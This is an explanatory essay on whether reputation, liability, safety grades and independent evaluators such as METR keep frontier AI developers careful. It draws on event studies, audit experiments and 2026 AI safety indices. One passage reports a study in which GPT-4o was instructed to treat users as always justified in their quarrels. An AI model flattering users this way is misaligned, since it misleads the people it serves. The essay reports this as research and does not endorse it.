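| Task | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

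In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

People also assumed the AI would share their tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted the AI would give away about three and a half more. People who used AI more didn't make better predictions. In a second experiment, 300 other subjects projected their tastes onto other people to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

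He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this mistake can lead people to hand too many decisions to an AI. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of the error. A user who acts without studying the problem loses 1 on average, and the AI's choice is always off by 2.1. A user who notices only half of that error expects to lose 1.10 by relying on the AI, and so doesn't use it. If a new version reduces the error to 1.9, the expected loss falls to 0.90. The user now relies on the AI whenever the effort of studying the problem would count as a larger loss than that, but then loses 3.61 and is worse off than before the improvement.

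A developer could gain customers in this way without deserving their trust. But the experiment measured only what people expected. Participants got no feedback between tasks, so it can't show how quickly customers would learn from using a model. It also studied economic choices with no single right answer, not dangerous behaviour. And a company can test a model before relying on it. The researchers accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. But they think people's habit of projecting their own tastes onto a model is more likely to last, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same model.

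### From a market stall to a frontier developer

In the laboratory, undertreating a customer saved a seller one euro, while a frontier developer could gain millions of dollars by skimping. If the business at risk grows in proportion, the deterrence condition gives the same result. But someone who would give up a euro to be honest might not give up a large bonus, and a company's decision rarely depends on one person's conscience. Journalists and outside researchers also have much more reason to investigate a frontier developer than a fruit stall, so the developer's skimping may be more likely to be discovered.

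The short laboratory game probably understates what reputation could do for a developer that doesn't know which sale will be its last. Schneider's result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since garages don't know their last sale either. But the laboratory game also made some kinds of cheating unusually easy to catch, because buyers knew after each round whether the treatment had worked.

A stallholder who sells a bad melon risks their own business. In a large company, a manager can gain from an early launch and leave before anyone finds the fault, while their colleagues remain at a company with a damaged reputation. Those colleagues may also know that tests were skipped and object, which no one in the experiments could do. A large company can also afford evidence of quality that would bankrupt a fruit stall, but buying an $8,000 machine would prove very little about a company with billions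 in revenue.

In all these experiments, bad products hurt only the customers who bought them, so the experiments don't test whether buyers would leave a seller whose product worked well for them but hurt somebody else.

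## What firms in other industries lost after safety failures

Companies often harm people who never bought anything from them. When the news comes out, the fall in a company's share price roughly measures how much investors expect the harm to cost it.

Economists measure these losses with an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price beyond what the market's movement would predict. Suppose a carmaker is worth $10 billion, and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day a newspaper reports that the carmaker's brakes fail, the market falls 1% and the carmaker's shares fall 6.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of that, so the news cost shareholders 5%, or $500 million.

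Suppose a company's market value falls by $500 million after a safety failure. If investors expect it to pay $60 million in fines, $140 million in damages and $100 million for repairs, those costs explain $300 million of the fall. Economists call the remaining $200 million the reputational loss, because it should reflect the worse terms that customers, suppliers and lenders will now offer the company.

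Any mistake in the other figures changes the remainder. If investors expected damages of $300 million, the reputational loss would be only $40 million. If they had already put the chance of faulty brakes at 40%, the share price would have fallen by only 60% of the full cost, so the full cost would be about $833 million and the reputational loss $533 million. The remainder can also include profits the company will lose because it has to stop what it was doing.

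Event studies cover only companies that somebody caught. They can therefore estimate what a company loses after discovery, but not how likely discovery is.

### Recalls, crashes and false accounts

The best-known early study is *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* by Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), which covered recalls of drugs and cars. They estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall, such as the cost of repairing or destroying the faulty products. Shares in competing firms fell too.

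Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence that either the recalling firms or their rivals lost significant value. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014, did find significant losses for recalling firms, though these varied by industry. Recalls probably cost shareholders money, but the twelvefold estimate looks unreliable for cars.

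Carmakers may suffer little from a recall because they recall cars so often, frequently for minor faults, that buyers learn little from one more. AI developers also correct their models all the time. If customers come to see corrections as routine, even correcting a serious fault may do little damage to a developer's reputation.

Investors react differently when a company is to blame. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines' shares fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those caused by pilot error, but not after other crashes. They attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. In *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (2015), Krieger and Chen found that manufacturers' shares quickly fell by nearly half a percent after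 a typical accident, and that the reaction differed strikingly depending on whether the manufacturer might have been at fault.

Blame for an AI accident can similarly fall on the developer or on the business that deployed the model. Aviation has flight recorders and public investigators to determine what caused a crash. If nobody can tell whether the model or the business's own software caused a failure, careful and careless developers will lose about the same amount, so developers will gain less from being careful.

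Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accepted that airline shares move sharply after accidents, but argued that this gives airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They attributed the movements to short-term trading by investors. If so, a sudden fall in an airline's share price may be a poor guide to how many passengers it will lose.

The largest reputational losses come from publishing false financial accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for doing this between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out.

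| Reason for the loss | Share of the loss | Percentage points of company value |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the inflated share price | 24.5% | 9.3 |
| Expected fines and lawsuits | 8.8% | 3.3 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | 25.3 |

The correction isn't really a penalty, since the shares should never have been worth that much. The reputational loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalties. It was larger for companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. The estimate of this loss may be somewhat too high, because investors who have caught a company lying may also distrust figures that nobody has corrected yet, and this method would count that as lost reputation.

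Even a loss this large didn't deter these 585 companies. Shareholders bear most of it, while the managers who falsify the accounts may hope that they will leave before the fraud is discovered, or that it never will be. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimated the chance of being caught by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their published accounts. The chance would be about 40% if every correction reflected misconduct, and about 80% if only half did. But neither count includes companies whose false accounts nobody noticed, so the true chance is probably lower.

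### When the victims aren't customers

The companies in the accounting cases had deceived investors, whose money they needed. AI's harm to outside victims is different, and two sets of studies suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used an unusual feature of British financial regulation. From 2001 to early 2011, regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it ended, then announced the finding and the penalty together. Investors almost never sued in Britain, so there were few further legal costs to estimate. From 341 cases, they selected 40 that involved listed companies and in which, as far as they could tell, the news hadn't leaked.

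In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors. In December 2002, for example, the regulator fined Abbey Life, part of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling policies linked to mortgages, and compensation came to £140 million. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders. The same month, for example, the regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £750,000 for breaking rules against money laundering.

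| Average, as a share of company value | Customers or investors wronged | Outsiders wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

Companies that had wronged outsiders paid larger fines, but their shares rose slightly. The rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between their share price changes and those of the other companies was. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together. The reputational loss was no larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which suggests that it wasn't just the loss of improper income.

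With only 14 cases involving outsiders, the study could have missed a true fall of around 2%. The gap between the groups also shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after allowing for differences such as company size, industry and date. But it remains significant, and Armour and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample of 80 less clear-cut cases. A more serious limitation is that many of the offences against outsiders were technical, such as failing to report trades properly, and had no obvious victims to appear on the news, whereas a cyberattack that shut down a hospital would.

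Pollution has obvious victims. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) includes the case of a Kerr-McGee storage tank that burst in 1986 and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. A larger study, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), found that polluters lost significant market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties.

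*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asset manager Mirova's summary of the later study, reports that across 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, the polluters' shares fell by an average of 1.69% when allegations first appeared. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the shares had fallen by 0.62%. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more market value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

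Mirova notes that the sample ends before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, either of which might have made pollution more damaging to a company's reputation. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss. Average legal penalties had grown in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies.

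Karpoff and colleagues illustrate the reason with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. People who fish downstream suffer, but the company's customers still get well-plated metal. Some customers may leave anyway, but the effect is too small to show up in the averages.

### What the contrast means for AI

The table applies these results to the developer in the earlier examples, whose customers' trust is worth 2,000. The developer could save 20 by skimping, δ is 0.95, and discovery would take a year. The last column shows how likely discovery would have to be for lost reputation alone to deter skimping.

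| If the developer lost as much as companies that… | Reputational loss at discovery | Discovery probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published false accounts | 506 | 5% |
| Wronged customers or investors in the British cases | 46 | 53% |
| Wronged outsiders in the British cases | 0 | No probability is high enough |
| Polluted | About 0 | No probability is high enough |

A developer that wrongs a customer could lose more than the British companies did. Many of those companies were large and had several businesses, and the larger ones lost proportionately less. Abbey Life was only one part of Lloyds, but a developer may depend on a single family of models.

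Publicity alone may not keep developers careful about harm to outsiders. In the pollution cases, companies lost about as much as the law made them pay. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer whose model helps a criminal may lose almost nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay, even if everyone knows what happened. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs to outsiders than for wrongs to customers. The larger penalties would make up for the one that the market doesn't impose.

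One reason to think AI developers might lose more than polluters is that their customers and victims overlap more. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud 1% of the population, chosen at random. About 1% of the developer's customers will be among the victims. If they all found out which model the criminals had used and left for good, the developer would lose 20 at the time of discovery. This effect is weakest when the harm is concentrated on a few people or organizations. If an attack did enormous damage to a single hospital, for example, the developer would lose at most one customer among the victims.

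The other reason is that an AI developer's customers have better grounds to treat harm to outsiders as a warning about their own safety. The developer's staff may test a model both for its usefulness to criminals and for its reliability with customers' files, whereas a metal plater's waste disposal has little to do with its plating. Volkswagen's customers had a similar reason to worry in 2015, when US regulators revealed that the company had fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. The extra pollution on the road harmed outsiders, but Volkswagen had also misled its buyers.

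### When one firm's failure costs its rivals

The Volkswagen scandal also hurt companies that weren't involved. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Bachmann and colleagues found that US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars fell after the scandal relative to those of non-German brands, and so did the German companies' share prices. American buyers evidently judged German cars in general by Volkswagen's conduct.

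Shared reputation of this kind can do much more damage when buyers know little about individual firms. In 2008, Chinese investigators found that dairy companies had been selling milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk appear richer in protein. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2022) examined the effect on exporters. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the trend in Chinese industry. The effect on other dairy firms was 64% as large, which implies a fall of about 54%. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they hadn't inspected.

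In 2007, US authorities announced 276 recalls of children's products, many because of lead paint. According to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009), a relatively small number of recalls by a few large manufacturers appears to have reduced sales and share values across their part of the industry. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), reviewing research on recalls, also report that a recall can affect other brands from the same country.

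*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) explains how such distrust can last. In the model, people see only part of an individual's record, so they also judge that person by the group's past behaviour. Members of a group with a bad reputation therefore gain little from a clean record. Some who would otherwise have behaved well then find it more profitable to cheat, which perpetuates the group's bad reputation.

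Suppose buyers hear about only half of the firms that have cheated. In an industry where 80% of firms are honest, a buyer can be 89% sure that a firm with a clean record is honest. In an industry where 20% are honest, the buyer can be only 33% sure. If buyers insist on being at least 60% sure, a clean record won't persuade them to buy from any firm in the second industry.

Tirole found that a group can get stuck in this state after a temporary shock. The distrust can outlast the members who caused it because new members inherit it. A short campaign against cheating may not help, because the group has to behave well for long enough to change what outsiders expect.

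When firms share a reputation, a firm can gain less from being careful if it thinks its rivals are careless. Going by the dairy figures, a firm that causes a scandal loses 84% of its exports, and a clean firm loses 54% if another firm causes one. Staying clean therefore prevents a loss of 84 percentage points if no other firm has a scandal, but only 30 if one does. With an even chance of a scandal elsewhere, the average is 57 points.

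But the same losses give firms a reason to make their rivals more careful. An honest dairy exporter that stood to lose more than half its sales would have gained a lot by preventing the contamination. AI developers in that position might share their methods for finding dangerous faults, agree on minimum tests, or ask the government to require such tests.

Suppose a scandal at one developer would cost each of four others 100, and a joint testing programme costing 30 would reduce the chance of a scandal by 10 percentage points. The programme would be worth 10 to each of the four, or 40 in total, so no single developer would pay for it alone even though they would gain by funding it together. They would have to agree on how to share the cost, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

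Firms that share a reputation also have a reason to keep each other's failures quiet. If a developer found a dangerous fault in a competitor's model, publishing it could scare away the developer's own customers too. Telling the competitor privately might get the fault fixed, but buyers would not learn which developer had been careless. Shared reputation could therefore make developers more careful before a release but make buyers less likely to find out about failures afterwards.

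Rivals don't always suffer when a firm recalls a product. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* found that competitors' shares rose briefly when a firm announced a recall, presumably because investors expected customers to switch. Where customers switch between firms instead of leaving the industry, rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults, and careful firms keep more of the reward for being careful.

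Frontier AI probably has some of both effects. Developers are few and well known, and a business that loses trust in one can switch to another, which should limit the damage to rivals. But developers use similar training methods, so a fault in one company's model is some evidence about the others. Customers who depend on AI for their work may be unable to stop using it, so a loss of trust in the whole industry may lead to demands for regulation instead of lower sales.

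### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits against manufacturers may add little if customers punish unsafe products effectively. They concluded that, for many widely sold products, the benefits of letting injured people sue may not justify the costs.

They considered three possible benefits of lawsuits. Lawsuits might make products safer, but manufacturers already lose sales when people hear about dangers, and regulators set safety standards. Lawsuits also raise the prices of risky products, which discourages people from buying too many of them, but legal costs push prices up further and may deter people from buying products worth having. Finally, lawsuits compensate victims, but many victims already have insurance.

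Polinsky and Shavell weighed these benefits against legal costs of roughly a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. They also noted that research on cars, small aircraft and vaccines hadn't shown that liability reduced accidents. They thought the case for liability was stronger for products that aren't widely sold, because buyers are less likely to hear about their dangers.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had underestimated liability's benefits for safety and compensation, and that studies of a few products couldn't show that it has no effect in general. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits. In their view, people injured by a defective product are entitled to hold the manufacturer to account, whether or not this makes future products safer.

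The British financial cases give Polinsky and Shavell some support. Private lawsuits were almost unknown, yet companies that wronged customers or investors suffered reputational losses more than seven times what they paid in fines and compensation. But investors learned about the misconduct from a regulator with legal powers to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell count regulation among the things that make lawsuits less necessary, so their argument is weaker for an industry with no such regulator. In that industry, lawsuits may be one of the few ways to force a company to hand over internal documents, and without lawsuits customers might never find out what the company did.

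Frontier models are widely sold and attract a lot of press attention, so they fit the argument well in those respects. For faults that customers can see, such as an agent deleting their files, the threat of lost sales may provide most of the deterrence that a lawsuit would. Poor medical advice fits less well, because patients often can't tell that the advice harmed them.

The argument that reputation keeps firms careful is weakest when the victims aren't customers, because it depends on customers punishing the manufacturer. If people harmed by a model they never used couldn't sue its developer, the developer might face no significant penalty except from regulators.

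## Grades, ratings and audits in place of customers' own judgement

Safety information can come out of a company through a lawsuit, or an expert can inspect the company and publish the result as a grade. The grade tells customers which developer to avoid without requiring them to understand testing.

In the deterrence condition, a good grader raises the probability that skimping is discovered and shortens the time until discovery. The developer with a δ of 0.8 that can save 20 by skimping is deterred only if the probability of discovery is at least 49% when discovery takes a year. If a grader reports within one quarter, a probability of 25% is enough.

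Los Angeles County began turning restaurant inspection scores into letter grades after a television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens in late 1997. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and restaurants had to post the grade card where customers would see it before sitting down. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

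The last figure made hygiene cards a favourite example of how publishing information can protect people. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. They applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

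The remaining evidence is the higher scores, which are hard to interpret by themselves. Kitchens may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become reluctant to record the one extra fault that turns an A into a B. Illness figures were supposed to show which explanation was right. No such figures exist for rare AI disasters, so a rising safety grade would be even harder to check against results.

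### Who keeps the grader honest

The inspectors in Los Angeles worked for the county, whereas credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, are usually paid by the borrowers they rate. The agencies have long argued that they wouldn't risk their reputation for one client's fee.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet modelled this argument in *Rating the Raters* (2009) and found that it holds only if the agency earns enough from business other than rating complex products. Suppose a false top rating brings in an extra fee of 10, and there is a 10% chance that the product fails and exposes the agency. If exposure would cost the agency future fees worth 60, the expected loss is 6, so it still gains by lying. If it would also lose another business worth 100, the expected loss rises to 16, which is more than the extra fee.

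In one paper's model, a rating agency that depends on complex products earns trust with strict ratings and, once its reputation is good enough, sometimes exploits that trust by being too lax. The paper considers a system in which a central platform, rather than the issuer, commissions and pays for the rating.

More competition among graders may not make their grades more reliable. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, gained ground. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Fitch had grown more in some industries than in others, however, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between its share and inflated ratings after allowing for lasting differences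 between industries.

The evidence from vehicle emissions tests is clearer, because drivers tend to go back to a lenient tester, as Hubbard found in California. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

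A developer that hires its own safety evaluator wants a pass, and if it's free to choose among evaluators, the strict ones will find less work.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested what happens when companies can't choose their own auditor. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, plants had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had the readings taken again, 59% did.

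For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These changes made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

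Because the researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, the experiment can't show how much each mattered. The plants also didn't clean up for fear of losing customers, since the audits went to officials who could fine a plant or close it. The trial therefore supports honest audits backed by a regulator, which are quite different from grades that work through reputation alone.

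### Letter grades for AI companies

The best-known attempt to grade frontier developers is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then awards letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling future systems that could threaten humanity. The companies don't pay for their grades, and they might suspect the institute of being too harsh rather than too lenient.

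The table shows overall grades from the first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The grades rose, but safety may not have improved. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition, and the panel changed. A company could also raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had.

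In the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic ranked first again and led in five of the six areas. The panel also criticized it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. A buyer who saw only the ranking would have missed this criticism. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) put more weight on the verdict that the whole industry was failing to deal with existential threats.

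Developers did respond, but some did so by weakening their safety commitments. According to Krishan, the 2026 edition found that companies had reversed bans on military use and abandoned their own red lines. In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Two years of public grading evidently didn't embarrass them enough to prevent this.

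Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence that grading can change developers' behaviour. It grades what companies disclose about their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data, computing power and known risks. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when ten developers averaged 37 points. Six months later the average was 58. The researchers had invited developers to submit reports, and through this process each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

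The improvement didn't last. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues put the average score at about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Part of the drop in the average reflects harder indicators and new companies, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure. Still, Meta probably wouldn't have let its score fall by nearly half if it valued the score.

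Transparency isn't the same as safety either, since a developer can describe a dangerous model in detail, and a careful one may keep quiet about its defences against theft. But disclosure makes skimping easier to discover, because an employee or a journalist can contradict a developer's published account of which tests it ran.

Neither index tracks what buyers do. Anthropic has come first in every edition of the safety index, yet far more US adults use ChatGPT than Claude. People choose chatbots for many other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the grades don't sway them. Probably few users have seen the grades, since they would have to look for the index on another website, whereas diners in Los Angeles saw the grade card at the restaurant door.

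### An evaluator inside the company

Graders who work from public documents can assess only what a company chooses to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic gave much closer access to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

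The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The evaluators were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Their combined hours were equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

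The material for the assessment included figures on the stages of model training, computing power, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to a list Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was limited, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

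METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Readers can't do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

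Anthropic alone decided what to remove, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. Anthropic said it made them because the information could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and arguably a safety reason, but it also fits the company's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell how much each counted.

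Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had set out terms for such work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), accepting that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received equipment and workspace in the company's offices. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up any right to block publication and could require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model design. The right METR described in November was wider, covering any non-public information.

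Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

Even so, the access let METR find that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 could have been more informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had written that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models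 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was accurate, so a court probably wouldn't call it a lie, but it was more reassuring than the private one. Customers couldn't have discovered the difference however long they used the product.

METR's other 2026 reviews of Anthropic were based on less information. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model was released. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August risk report and was based on the company's own document.

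| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Company's answers and 212 benchmark scores, plus ten business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or cut it, but did neither |
| Research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could cut any non-public information, and cut most of the key evidence |

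The company used its power most in the review with the deepest access, perhaps because it had more to hide from competitors. Outsiders therefore can't judge a review by how much the reviewers saw. A limited review that anyone can check may be more useful to a sceptical buyer than a detailed one that has to be taken on trust.

METR doesn't depend on fees, so the credit rating problem doesn't arise in its usual form, but it does need access from developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. METR acknowledges on its home page that several developers have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as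 well as evaluations.

None of this seems to have made METR reluctant to criticize. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's previous risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected in particular to the company's use of a small staff survey as evidence. Anthropic then invited METR back with more access, as a company would if it wanted a reputation for accepting criticism.

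One good relationship is still a weak basis for a grading system. Under the Gujarat method, a central body would pay the evaluators and randomly assign them to developers. That requires a pool of qualified evaluators, but Anthropic names only three organizations that it already works with in that role: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Developers would also have to open their offices to evaluators they hadn't picked, and they can refuse unless a law requires it.

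### What users do with a warning

Even an honest grade has no effect on reputation unless it changes what customers do. The melon buyers in Bai's experiment trusted an engraved label and ignored a sticker. Two experiments from 2026 tested labels on AI.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

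The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them slightly less likely to say they would use it again. The largest drop in willingness to return was small, at 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had seen the warning would be less keen to return than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

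But people who had read the warning were no more willing to apologize or make amends, felt just as understood, and were nearly as convinced that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection. Their data don't quite exclude a small benefit. They had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations, and the margin of error for both stronger warnings' effects on people's belief that they were right reached about 0.2.

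The label more or less failed to protect users. The result is less bleak for reputation, because deterrence depends on whether customers come back, and a few might not. A developer that lost 1% or 2% of its users to a warning would have some reason to make its model less flattering, even if the warning protected nobody who read it. However, the experiment measured intentions after a single chat, and every participant got the same flattering chatbot. It can't show whether people would pick an unflattering one if both were on offer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which users tended to prefer the flattering one.

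People may also pay for a label, at least when the danger is to themselves. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people shopped on a simulated website. They could take a standard basket worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI system and get a basket worth 35. If their data leaked, a seller's pricing software would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A third of the participants faced the same odds of a surcharge from a lottery instead of a leak.

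With known odds, about half chose the AI system, whether the threat was a leak or the lottery. With vague odds, the lottery group still chose it 56% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had disclosed their preferences and 34% for those who had disclosed their age, sex and income. So customers turned away when the odds were vague, and a precise number might have kept them. A grader who could put a figure on a developer's risk would help a careful developer and might also help a mediocre one.

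Participants then bid for a label that would let them avoid leaks entirely in a second round. No one should have bid more than 15 coins, because the AI basket was worth only 15 more than the standard one. People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. When the chance of a leak was 30%, AI users bid 17.3, although the expected loss was 9 coins. Those who learned that their data had leaked then raised their bids by about 3 coins.

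Erlei and colleagues take this as strong demand for transparency. The result is encouraging, but bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would also average 15. People in the lottery group, who had no leak to fear, bid about as much as the others. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so the sums were around 35 cents. The label was also perfectly accurate by design, and everyone knew it. A label that prevented only half of the leaks would have saved a user facing the 30% risk 4.5 coins on average.

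The buyers in this experiment were paying to protect themselves, so their bids can't show what anyone would pay for a label that protected strangers.

### How long a grade stays valid

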